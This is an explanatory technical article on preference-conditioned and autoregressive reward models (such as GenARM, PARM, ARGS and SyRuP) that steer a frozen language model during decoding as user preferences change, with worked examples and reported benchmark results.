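# Preference-conditioned reward models for steering language-model decoding under changing preferences

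## Steering a frozen language model with a reward

A preference-conditioned reward model scores a language model's output according to a given set of priorities, and the scores change with the priorities. Developers use the scores to steer the language model, called the base model, which is usually larger than the reward model. At each step as the base model writes, the scores make some continuations more likely and others less, while its parameters stay frozen. This is a form of test-time alignment, which adjusts a language model's behaviour during use instead of training it further. It is meant to let the same two models serve people who want different things.

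An assistant with one fixed idea of a good answer will fail somebody when preferences change over time or differ between people. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) describes a user who enjoys Socratic discussion and, when asking whether it is better to be respected or liked, would want some questions in return. The same user later becomes a chief executive and wants a direct framework for deciding, but never tells the assistant that this preference has changed. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu et al., 2025) points out that an expert and a beginner may want different answers to the same question about a concept.

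### Next tokens and learned rewards

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these steps:

π_base(y|x) = π_base(y₁|x) · π_base(y₂|x, y₁) · π_base(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

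These probabilities reflect the text and examples used in training and don't separately measure how good a response is. A reward model provides that measure as a number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y.

People find it easier to compare two responses than to grade one, so the training data usually consist of choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out the standard recipe. A language model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a human labeller picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, then links the choice to the hidden rewards:

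P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three has a 95% chance. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the labeller chose and y_l the one the labeller rejected. A pair has a loss of about 0.05 if the model scores the chosen response three points higher than the rejected one, and about 3.05 if three points lower, so pairs in the wrong order tend to change the parameters more. The reward model is typically a copy of a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

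The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt.

The labellers also disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites three studies in which labellers agreed with each other on 68% to 72% of comparisons, and with the researchers on 63% to 77%. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness or near-ties, but some presumably comes from people wanting different things, and a single reward averages over those differences.

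### Reward minus a penalty

Korbak and colleagues show that choosing the language model with the highest expected reward removes variety from its output. If one response to a prompt scores highest, the model maximises expected reward by giving that response all the probability. This would happen even with a perfect reward, because the objective does not reward variety. In practice, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent, which researchers have seen in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Rafailov and colleagues add that a reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, so its scores mean little once the language model drifts far from such text.

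The usual remedy is to charge for the drift. For each prompt, the objective becomes

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where the expectation runs over responses y drawn from the new model π. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of departure. Its inverse, 1/β, is the guidance strength: how much the reward counts against the base model's own probabilities.

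This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of π*, the objective is β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero exactly when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

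For example, suppose only two responses are possible, the base model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the less likely response's probability by exp(2), about 7.4, and after rescaling it is 0.65. With β = 4 it rises only to 0.29, and with β = 0.5 it reaches 0.93. The base model's probabilities always affect the result. If the base model makes one response a thousand times less likely than another, that response needs a reward about 6.9β higher to become equally likely.

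Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and π* as the posterior.

### Why the reward can act during decoding

One way to approximate the solution π* is to fine-tune the language model's parameters. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this by trial and error. Direct Preference Optimization (Rafailov et al.) is simpler. It rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, so Z(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Both methods produce parameters that are specific to one reward and one β.

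The alternative is to leave the base model alone and carry out the multiplication while it writes. Taking logarithms makes the division of labour plain:

log π*(y|x) = log π_base(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

The base model and the reward model each supply one term, and the two are combined only during decoding. Korbak and colleagues treat such decoding-time methods and fine-tuning as two ways of approximating the same distribution. Their crudest example of a decoding-time method is a filter that discards unacceptable outputs and samples again.

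The obstacle is computing Z(x), which sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of a hundred tokens, too many to sum over. For a single next token, the sum is short. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) solves the same kind of penalised problem over the N most probable next tokens. As before, the solution multiplies each token's base probability by the exponential of its scaled score, then divides by the sum of these N products. This requires a score for every candidate token, which a reward model built for finished responses does not provide. Autoregressive reward models provide these scores because they are themselves language models, and their log-probability for each token serves as its reward.

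This approach suits changing preferences because r can still be chosen during decoding. Swapping in a different reward, or raising or lowering β, takes effect at the next token.

### Objectives, weights and trade-offs

"Better" covers several qualities that people can want in different amounts. An objective is one such quality, for instance helpfulness, harmlessness or humour, with its own reward rᵢ. A preference vector α = (α₁, …, α_k) states how much each of k objectives matters, in non-negative weights that sum to one. The usual way to use it is linear scalarisation, which turns the separate rewards into one by taking their weighted sum:

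r_α(x, y) = α₁r₁(x, y) + α₂r₂(x, y) + … + α_k r_k(x, y)

*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward in the penalised objective with this sum. The solution keeps the same form, with π* proportional to π_base(y|x) · exp(r_α(x, y)/β). A weighted sum cannot express every preference a person might have, but nearly all work on steering with several rewards starts from it.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) shows how the weights change a model's response to the question "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" The model was trained to follow a preference vector written into its prompt. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, elk and other game. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about licences and local law. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer. The table gives invented scores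 for these three responses and a fourth, weaker one. In α, the helpfulness weight comes first and the harmlessness weight second.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | α = (1, 0) | α = (0.5, 0.5) | α = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of animals | 9 | 3 | **9** | 6 | 3 |
| List with advice on licences and law | 8 | 6 | 8 | **7** | 6 |
| Refusal | 1 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | **10** |
| Vague remark that hunting is popular | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

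With these numbers, the plain list has the highest weighted score when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.75, the list with advice when it is between about 0.36 and 0.75, and the refusal when it is lower. The vague remark never has the highest score because the list with advice scores higher on both objectives. The other three responses form the Pareto front, so switching from one of them to another improves one objective but worsens the other.

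Researchers usually draw the front for models rather than single responses. They fix a preference vector, generate responses to many prompts, and plot the average of each reward as one point, then repeat with other vectors. Rame, Couairon and colleagues did this for news summaries in *Rewarded soups* (2023), with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They note that the true front is unknown in real applications, since better data or a better training algorithm could push it outwards. A published front therefore shows what one procedure achieved. Not every pair of objectives conflicts. Lee and colleagues found that their reward models for summary quality and faithfulness scored responses almost independently on a summarisation task, which left little trade-off to plot.

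### Four kinds of change

Preferences can shift in four ways, and they make different demands on a system.

Preferences can change because a different user starts using the system. The objectives stay the same, but their weights, α, change. Xie and colleagues write the reward as r(x, y, u), where u is the user. It is normally clear that the user has changed, but a good α for a new user is hard to find because one person's interactions are often too few to learn much from.

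A user's preferences may change from one request to the next. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a daily journey, where time, cost, comfort and reliability all matter. An important meeting or a travelling companion can change their relative importance for one trip, and the usual priorities return the next day. A system has to detect such a change from the request or its context, and if it stored the new weights permanently, it would apply the wrong ones the next day.

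The same user may also change over time, like the new chief executive. Li and colleagues describe the user's preferences as a hidden state that stays constant for a while and then jumps after a life event. To measure how often this happens, they followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Before a planned event, each participant named six preferences that it might affect and rated them on a seven-point scale, then rated them again about two weeks later. In 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, between two and five of the six preferences moved by at least three points. Such large shifts are common enough to matter over months of use. Yet most events did not produce one, even among preferences the participants had picked as likely to be affected, so an assistant that revised its estimate of the user's preferences after every piece of news would often overreact. The ratings covered things like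 food, daily rhythms, risk and work style, so they are better evidence of how often people change than of how a weight on helpfulness or humour would move.

Adding an objective requires a new reward, whereas changing the balance among existing objectives does not. Suppose a system handles helpfulness and harmlessness, and its users now want humour. The preference vector gains an entry, but reweighting the two existing rewards cannot measure how funny a response is. Someone has to obtain a reward for humour, usually by collecting comparisons and training on them. According to Chen and colleagues, both kinds of change lead to costly retraining when developers build the trade-off into the language model. With guidance at decoding time, a new objective requires training only the reward model, and a changed balance requires no training.

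### The cost of training the language model instead

A developer who can train the language model itself has other ways to cover many preference vectors. The most direct is to train a separate model for each vector, but at steps of 0.1, two objectives require 11 models, three require 66 and four require 286. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that there are often fewer than five objectives but no such limit on users' preferences. Rewarded Soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, trains one expert per objective from a shared starting point and averages the experts' parameters in the proportions given by α. Its front was slightly worse than that of separately trained models on one summarisation dataset and slightly better on another. A third option is to train a single policy that takes the preference weights from its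 prompt, in the form "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Lee and colleagues compared the training time of all three on one task, using a base model with seven billion parameters. Eleven separate models took 101.94 GPU hours, Rewarded Soups took 18.53, and their single policy took 8.95 and matched or exceeded the results of the separate models. Training time alone is therefore a weak argument against the single policy at that size. A stronger argument is that all three approaches alter the base model, which requires access to its parameters, takes more compute as the model grows and has to be repeated for its successor. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, leave the base model untouched and train one reward model that takes α as an input, but they have to run both models for every token.

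### Changing weights in reinforcement learning

Research on changing preference weights predates large language models. In *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005) studied an agent whose objectives have numerical weights that vary over time. Their method stores policies learned under earlier weights. When the weights change, the agent takes the stored policy that scores best under the new ones and continues learning from there instead of starting from scratch. Natarajan and Tadepalli reasoned that a small number of policies might cover the infinitely many weight vectors well, and found that this held in a network-routing problem and in a version of Buridan's ass, the puzzle of the donkey caught between two piles of food.

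A store of policies worked for problems small enough to list every situation in a table. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) moved to problems where the agent sees only images, and replaced the store with one neural network that takes the weight vector as an input. They tested it on a simulated mining cart that collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel, with weights representing the day's prices. In the default version, the possible prices fall into seven regions, each with its own best policy, such as collecting nothing when fuel is expensive enough.

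A network trained only on the current preference weights tends to forget what it learned under earlier ones. Abels and colleagues therefore trained theirs on each recorded experience twice, once with the current weights and once with weights drawn at random from those it had already encountered. The agent adapted quickly to abrupt weight changes and also learned good policies when the weights changed regularly. In their system, the network that takes the weights as input also chooses the actions. A preference-conditioned reward model also takes the weights as input, but it only scores text, so the base model that writes the text does not need to be trained on them.

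## From rewards for whole responses to guidance for each token

The formula for π* applies to complete responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. At each step the software has only a prefix s (the prompt and the tokens written so far) and must choose the next token v. For that choice, the formula implies

π*(v|s) ∝ π_base(v|s) · E[exp(r(x, y)/β)]

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and the expectation is over the complete responses that the base model might write after s and v. The right score for a token therefore depends on everything that could follow it and, like Z(x), is impractical to compute exactly.

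Suppose the base model assigns equal probability to two tokens. Every continuation of the first token earns a reward of 1. Half the continuations of the second earn 0 and the other half earn 2. With β = 1, the first token's factor is exp(1), about 2.72, and the second token's is the average of exp(0) and exp(2), about 4.19. The second token should therefore have a probability of 0.61. Both tokens have the same average reward, but the second is favoured because later steering can make the continuations that earn 2 more likely. Practical methods replace the expectation of the exponentiated reward with something that takes less compute to calculate.

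### Scoring unfinished text

One easily computed substitute is the score that an ordinary reward model gives to the unfinished text. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) takes the base model's k most probable next tokens, appends each one to the prefix, and runs the reward model on each result. A candidate's score is the base model's score for the token plus w · r(s, v), where w is the guidance strength. ARGS then picks the highest-scoring candidate or samples among the k.

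They tested this with a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between pairs of assistant replies, based on helpfulness and harmlessness. With ten candidates and w = 1.5, the average reward was 19.56% higher than when the base model always wrote its most probable token. The same reward model guided the decoding and measured this gain, so the figure mostly confirms that the search worked. GPT-4 separately compared replies to 300 prompts and rated the guided reply better or equal in 64.33% of cases. Raising w increased the average reward only up to a point, and the replies fitted their prompts less well when w was large.

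The weakness of ARGS is that its reward model is trained only on finished responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that such training puts no constraint on the scores of unfinished ones. A reward model could fit every comparison perfectly while giving zero to every prefix until the last token, and guidance from it would not affect the base model's choices until then. The theorem only shows that this is possible, and a real neural network will probably give prefixes meaningful scores. But *TreeBoN* (2024) reports that a reward model's score for the first third of a response has little correlation with its score for the full response, even if the fragment ends at a natural break in meaning.

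To fix this, Rashid and colleagues also train the reward model on prefixes. They cut both responses in a comparison to the same length and label the prefix of the preferred response as preferred. Many of these labels are arbitrary, since two responses can begin equally well and diverge later. With enough data, though, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that the first prefix leads to the preferred response.

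On summaries of Reddit posts, this raised the average reward from 1.57 with ARGS to 2.36, as measured by a separate reward model. Best-of-N, which generates several complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, scored 2.2 with ten responses. On dialogue, the gain over ARGS was within the margin of error (−0.88 against −0.97 for ARGS), and best-of-N scored much higher, at 0.17.

Both methods run the reward model once per candidate. Rashid and colleagues estimate that scoring ten candidates per token adds 4.3 times the base model's own computation for the small GPT2-large, but only 0.47 times for a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is about twenty times the size of the reward model. Best-of-N with ten responses always adds nine times the base model's computation.

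### Looking ahead

A reward model built for finished responses can score partial ones after the base model extends them. In *DeAL*, Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) let the base model continue from each candidate token for a fixed number of tokens, then score the longer text. They argue that a fragment often cannot show whether the finished answer will be harmless or stay under a word limit. In one test, the model had to write a sentence containing three to five given words. With instructions alone, 62% of sentences from Falcon-7B-Instruct and 30% from the weaker Dolly-v2-3B contained every word. With ten candidates and a lookahead of 32 tokens, those shares rose to 80% and 51%.

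DeAL accepts any score that can be computed on text, including a simple rule such as a word count. But with ten candidates of 32 tokens each, it discards up to 320 tokens for every one it keeps. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, later measured DeAL at 16.83 times the base model's normal time per token.

A value function predicts the final reward from the prefix, which avoids writing the continuations. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a separate model to estimate V(s), the average reward that a response will earn if the base model completes it from s. At each step, the software multiplies the base model's probability for v by the exponential of V(s, v)/β. They train V in two ways:

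- In CD-FUDGE, the base model writes complete responses and the reward model scores them. V then learns to predict the final score from every prefix of each response.
- In CD-Q, V learns to be consistent from one token to the next. Its value for a prefix should equal the average of its values after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. At the end of a response it should equal the reward. This works on existing text, but training still needs the base model's probabilities.

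Token-by-token guidance with either version did little to improve helpfulness and harmlessness. The value functions may have been too inaccurate, since they picked the preferred response in 63% of test comparisons, against 71% for the reward model they had learned from. Results were much better when the base model wrote several candidate blocks of tokens and the software kept the one with the highest value, although best-of-N still did better. When the reward was the length of the response, choosing among six blocks at a time did about as well as choosing among 50 complete responses. The blockwise method also kept its performance when V was used with a different base model without retraining, so V does not depend entirely on the model that produced its training data, but a new reward requires a new value function.

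Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, object that V assumes an unguided base model will finish the response, although guidance continues to the end. In the two-token example, V is 1 for both tokens, so guidance leaves them equally likely. Their method instead completes the response with a model that has already had alignment training. With β = 1, such a model would reach the continuation worth 2 about 88% of the time, so the second token's estimated value would be 1.76. The exact value is 1.43, because it subtracts a penalty for π*'s drift from the base model.

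They report up to 1.45 times the average reward of Controlled Decoding. But the method needs a suitable aligned model to start from, and it is slow. Xu and colleagues timed it at 130.53 seconds for 128 tokens, compared with 7.74 seconds for ARGS. It took this long even though the implementation stopped each continuation after 20 tokens to save time, which meant the reward model was again often scoring unfinished text.

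### GenARM: token probabilities as rewards

GenARM, the method of Xu and colleagues, scores tokens with an autoregressive reward model, π_r. The reward for a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

r(x, y) = log π_r(y₁|x) + log π_r(y₂|x, y₁) + log π_r(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) + …

Training uses the same comparisons as an ordinary reward model and nearly the same loss:

−log σ(β_r · [log π_r(y_w|x) − log π_r(y_l|x)])

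The constant β_r scales the difference in total log-probability between two responses. With β_r = 0.05, the value in the main experiment, a difference of 20 corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the response with the higher log-probability.

Individual tokens have no labels, and the loss constrains only the total rewards of whole responses. But each total is a sum of token rewards that depend on the text so far, so training has to spread the credit over tokens. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a harmlessness reward model and two answers to a question about dealing with people who disagree with you. The model gave high rewards to the words "respect" and "kind" in one answer and low rewards to "ignore" and "cruel" in the other.

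GenARM's loss resembles that of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), but DPO measures each log-probability relative to a fixed reference model, normally the starting version of the model being trained. GenARM's loss has no reference model, so developers can pair the trained reward model with different base models. Training took 12,162 seconds, compared with 11,722 for an ordinary reward model of about the same size.

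During decoding, the rule is

π(v|s) ∝ π_base(v|s) · π_r(v|s)^(1/β)

This is the earlier formula applied to one token, where exp(r/β) becomes π_r^(1/β) because r is log π_r. Running each model once gives the factors for the entire vocabulary, so the method doesn't require a separate run for each candidate or any lookahead.

### Which distributions this can reach

Xu and colleagues prove that an autoregressive reward model can lead to any π* that an ordinary reward model can, even though its rewards must be log-probabilities. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor π*, so any reward r(x, y) can be lowered by the logarithm of the sum of exp(r(x, z)) over all responses z. The result is the logarithm of a probability distribution, and it is the only log-probability reward equivalent to r.

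The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to rankings, and that the target is the solution of the penalised objective. It also assumes that π_r can be any distribution, while a real reward model has a limited size and learns from a limited number of comparisons.

The theorem also concerns the probabilities of whole responses, which the decoding rule does not reproduce exactly. The formula for π* divides the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same number, Z(x), but the decoding rule rescales the probabilities at every token by an amount that depends on the prefix. Suppose both models give the first tokens A and B equal probability. After A, both give the same ending a probability of 1. After B, the base model gives the two possible endings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reward model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With β = 1, the whole-response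 formula gives A a probability of 0.85, because each response that starts with B has a low probability under one of the models. The decoding rule gives A a probability of 0.5, because it chooses the first token using only first-token probabilities, and the models differ only at the next token.

A different reward model would remove the discrepancy. If π_r(v|s) is proportional to (π*(v|s)/π_base(v|s))^β, the decoding rule yields π* exactly, so token-level guidance can in principle reach the same distributions. But GenARM's loss does not train the reward model toward this form, because it fits totals over complete responses and does not include the base model.

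Xu and colleagues also mention an interpretation under which the token scores do account for later consequences. It assumes that people choose the response with less regret, meaning the one whose steps are closer to the best available, rather than the one with the higher total reward. Under this assumption, the same loss recovers an advantage function, which measures how good a token is relative to the alternatives, taking into account what follows.

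### Several objectives at once

With several objectives, GenARM trains one autoregressive reward model for each and uses the preference vector to set the exponents:

π(v|s) ∝ π_base(v|s) · π_r1(v|s)^(α₁/β) · … · π_rk(v|s)^(α_k/β)

The table shows a worked example of one step with three possible tokens, β = 1 and two objectives. In each preference vector, the helpfulness weight comes first.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
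|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Helpfulness reward model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Harmlessness reward model | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Result with α = (0.8, 0.2) | **0.64** | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Result with α = (0.2, 0.8) | 0.29 | **0.37** | 0.34 |

With α = (0.8, 0.2), token A gets 0.5 · 0.6^0.8 · 0.1^0.2, which is about 0.210. The same calculation gives 0.090 for B and 0.029 for C, and dividing each by their sum of 0.328 gives the probabilities in the table. When the weights are swapped, B becomes the most likely token. The harmlessness model scores C highest, but B still beats C because the base model gives B a higher probability.

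Guidance strength can change which token is most likely. With α = (0.2, 0.8), lowering β to 0.5 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.14, 0.37 and 0.49, so C leads. Raising β to 2 gives 0.39, 0.34 and 0.27, which restores the base model's order.

The weights are easiest to interpret when the reward models have comparable scales. Separate training does not guarantee this, so equal weights may not give the models equal influence. Xu and colleagues used β_r = 0.5 for helpfulness and β_r = 0.01 for harmlessness. When they varied the balance during decoding, they used exponents from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and from 0 to 5 for harmlessness.

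### What it takes to run

The software needs the base model's probabilities at every step and must be able to choose the next token itself. Unlike fine-tuning, the method does not require access to the model's parameters, but it cannot be used with a service that returns only finished text.

The two models also need the same vocabulary, because the decoding rule multiplies their probabilities for the same token. If one model treats "unkind" as a single token while the other splits it into "un" and "kind", their probabilities are for different tokens. Xu and colleagues took both models from the same family in each experiment. Reward models that score text as a whole don't need a shared vocabulary, so Rashid and colleagues could use a DeBERTa reward model with Llama 2.

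Guided decoding runs both the base model and the reward model for every token. With a base model of 1.5 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues measured 24.4 milliseconds per token without guidance, 68.2 with GenARM and 125.0 with ARGS. GenARM also raised peak memory from 2.9 to 6.4 gigabytes. The relative overhead falls when the base model is much larger than the reward model, but rises with the number of objectives. Using a separate reward model for each of k objectives means running all k beside the base model, as Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) note in *UniARM*. A single reward model for all objectives avoids this.

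Guidance strength needs tuning for each pair of models and each kind of task. When Xu and colleagues moved ARGS from short dialogue replies to longer answers, the original weight of 1.5 produced gibberish, and they had to reduce it to 0.4. They attribute the problem to inaccurate scores on unfinished text. GenARM's weight, 1/β, may also need retuning when the reward model changes. A reward model trained with a smaller β_r needs larger differences in log-probability to fit the same comparisons, so the same 1/β can steer decoding much more strongly.

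### Small reward models and large base models

The reward model and the base model are combined only through their token probabilities, so they can differ in size. A smaller reward model only has to favour the better options among tokens that are already plausible under the larger base model. It does not have to write a good answer by itself, because the base model's probabilities still reflect its knowledge and fluency.

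Xu and colleagues tested this with Tulu 2, a family of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained one 7B reward model to guide all three base models, then compared the results with DPO-trained models of each size. They used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, in this case the 7B base model. GenARM beat DPO at 7B and nearly matched it at 13B. At 70B, it recovered more than 70% of the improvement from DPO training, without any training of the 70B model itself.

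GenARM beat best-of-N in direct comparison and when the 7B base model supplied the reference answers. Against GPT-4's answers, GenARM had the higher unadjusted win rate, but best-of-N with 16 responses had the higher length-adjusted win rate, surpassing even the 70B DPO model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-N's much shorter responses, which the adjustment favours when the reference answers are long. Best-of-N also needed the large model to generate 16 responses for each one it returned.

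### GenARM's first results and a later test

The main single-objective experiment, from 2024, used HH-RLHF with a 7B base model and a 7B reward model. GPT-4 compared the methods' replies to 300 prompts, with each reply limited to 128 tokens. One competing method, CARDS, repeatedly generates short segments and uses an ordinary reward model to select among them.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
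|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM against ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| GenARM against Transfer Q | 66.2% | 5.9% | 27.9% |
| GenARM against CARDS | 54.7% | 5.2% | 40.1% |
| GenARM against DPO | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |
| ARGS against DPO | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% |

GenARM's lead over ARGS and Transfer Q is large. Its three-point lead over DPO could easily be due to chance with only 300 prompts, so the result is best treated as a tie. Still, ARGS lost badly to the same DPO model, while GenARM roughly matched it without changing the base model. GenARM took 7.28 seconds to generate 128 tokens, slightly less than ARGS and far less than CARDS, which took 87.09 seconds.

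In 2026, Kim and colleagues tested GenARM on a different task, following system prompts. These are a developer's standing instructions on things like persona, style or safety rules. All the reward-based methods learned from the same roughly 65,000 comparisons. They were tested on Multifaceted-Bench, which pairs ordinary requests with unfamiliar system prompts. The table shows their average scores from an AI judge, on a scale from 1 to 5.

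| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 3.25 | 3.81 | 3.91 |
| ARGS | 3.19 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Best-of-N | 3.60 | 3.92 | 4.04 |
| GenARM | 3.74 | 4.08 | 4.18 |
| SyRuP | **3.95** | **4.23** | **4.32** |

GenARM was the strongest of the earlier methods with all three base models, which supports the original finding on newer models and a new task. With the smallest model, ARGS did worse than no guidance. SyRuP, Kim and colleagues' method, beat GenARM throughout. It replaces the separate reward model with a small scoring component that reads the base model's internal states, and adds a contrastive signal, the difference between the base model's token scores with the real system prompt and with a neutral one. It took 2.18 times as long per token as the base model alone, compared with 2.80 times for GenARM, and used less than half the memory.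 However, it requires access to the base model's internal states and a newly trained component for each base model.

SyRuP and GenARM scored closer together on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses obey explicit instructions. SyRuP averaged 59.18% across the three base models and GenARM averaged 58.50%, though GenARM was slightly ahead on the largest model.

The contrastive signal needs no reward training. Used alone with the smallest base model, it scored 3.68 on Multifaceted-Bench, close to GenARM's 3.74, while SyRuP's learned reward alone scored 3.43. When developers can state a preference in the system prompt, amplifying the prompt's effect on the base model may therefore provide much of the benefit of a trained reward model.

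## Building the preference vector into the reward model

GenARM uses the preference vector α only during decoding, when it combines its separate reward models. PARM and UniARM instead each train one autoregressive reward model that takes α as an input.

### What joint training is meant to repair

Separate reward models take more compute to run than a single model, and Lin and colleagues, who developed PARM, argue that separate models may also work poorly together. A helpfulness model learns only from helpfulness labels, so its training doesn't measure what happens when decoding adds its scores to those of a harmlessness model.

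In an invented example, a user asks how to pick a lock, and the base model is equally likely to open with "Sure" or "Sorry". The helpfulness model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.02, and the harmlessness model gives the reverse. With equal weights and β = 1, both openings get the same factor, √(0.6 · 0.02), or about 0.11. A user who wanted a balance could get full instructions half the time and a refusal the other half. A better compromise might open with advice for people locked out of their own homes, but neither model learned to favour it. Lin and colleagues infer such conflicts from GenARM's results, which cluster in parts of the Pareto front and leave gaps elsewhere, but they do not trace the conflicts to particular tokens.

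Joint training puts the trade-off into the loss. For each preference vector, the reward model's parameters θ(α) should minimise

α₁ℓ₁(θ(α)) + α₂ℓ₂(θ(α)) + … + α_kℓ_k(θ(α))

where ℓᵢ is GenARM's loss on comparisons labelled for objective i.

If pᵢ is the probability that a labeller judging objective i prefers the first response, the weighted loss is smallest when the model predicts α₁p₁ + … + α_kp_k. This prediction is a weighted average of preference probabilities, whereas GenARM takes a weighted sum of the rewards that determine those probabilities.

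Suppose the first response leads by 4 points on helpfulness and trails by 1 on harmlessness, so its probabilities of being preferred are 98% and 27%. With equal weights, the weighted rewards put it ahead by 1.5 points, but the averaged probability is 63%, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.5. With α = (0.3, 0.7), the weighted rewards still put it ahead by 0.5 points, but the averaged probability is 48%, so a jointly trained model would score the second response slightly higher. A very large lead on one objective therefore counts for less under joint training. It is unclear which rule better matches what a user means by a weight of 30%.

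Chen and colleagues object that a weighted sum and a jointly trained reward model each reduce competing objectives to one signal, which can hide conflicts between the objectives. Their method, CAGE, keeps the reward models separate and needs no joint training, but it still has to run all of them.

### A small matrix that depends on the preferences

A reward model can have billions of parameters, and a preference vector has only a few entries. Lin and colleagues connect the two through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a pretrained weight matrix θ₀ unchanged and trains a small addition to it:

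θ = θ₀ + sBA

If θ₀ is an m × n matrix, B is m × r and A is r × n. The rank r is small, and s is a fixed scaling factor. A compresses the layer's input to r numbers, and B expands them into an adjustment to the layer's output. If θ₀ is 4,096 × 4,096 and r = 8, B and A together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in θ₀.

PARM places an r-by-r matrix between them:

θ(α) = θ₀ + sB W(α) A

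W mixes the r compressed numbers before B expands them, and it is the only part that depends on the preferences. Producing the few entries of W from α takes far less computation than producing all of B and A.

Lin and colleagues then split the addition into two terms, because different objectives probably rely on some of the same knowledge:

B W(α) A = B₁W₁A₁ + B₂W₂(α)A₂

The term with W₁ is the same for every preference vector, while the term with W₂(α) changes with the vector. In the experiments, each term has rank 4. These adapters are added to the query, key and value matrices of the attention layers, which determine what information each token takes from the tokens before it.

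A linear layer turns the k preference weights into the entries of W₂. This amounts to learning one small matrix Mᵢ for each objective and averaging them:

W₂(α) = α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + … + α_kM_k

The table shows an invented example with rank 2, where M₁ is for helpfulness and M₂ is for harmlessness. Semicolons separate the rows of each matrix. The last column shows the result when A₂ compresses the layer's input to (2, 1).

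| α | W₂(α) | W₂(α) applied to (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | [1, 0; 0, 0.2] | (2, 0.2) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | [0.6, 0.2; −0.3, 0.6] | (1.4, 0) |
| (0, 1) | [0.2, 0.4; −0.6, 1] | (0.8, −0.2) |

With equal weights, the first result is 0.6 · 2 + 0.2 · 1 = 1.4 and the second is −0.3 · 2 + 0.6 · 1 = 0, so B₂ adds 1.4 times its first column to the layer's output and nothing from its second. The second column's contribution changes sign between putting all the weight on helpfulness and putting it all on harmlessness.

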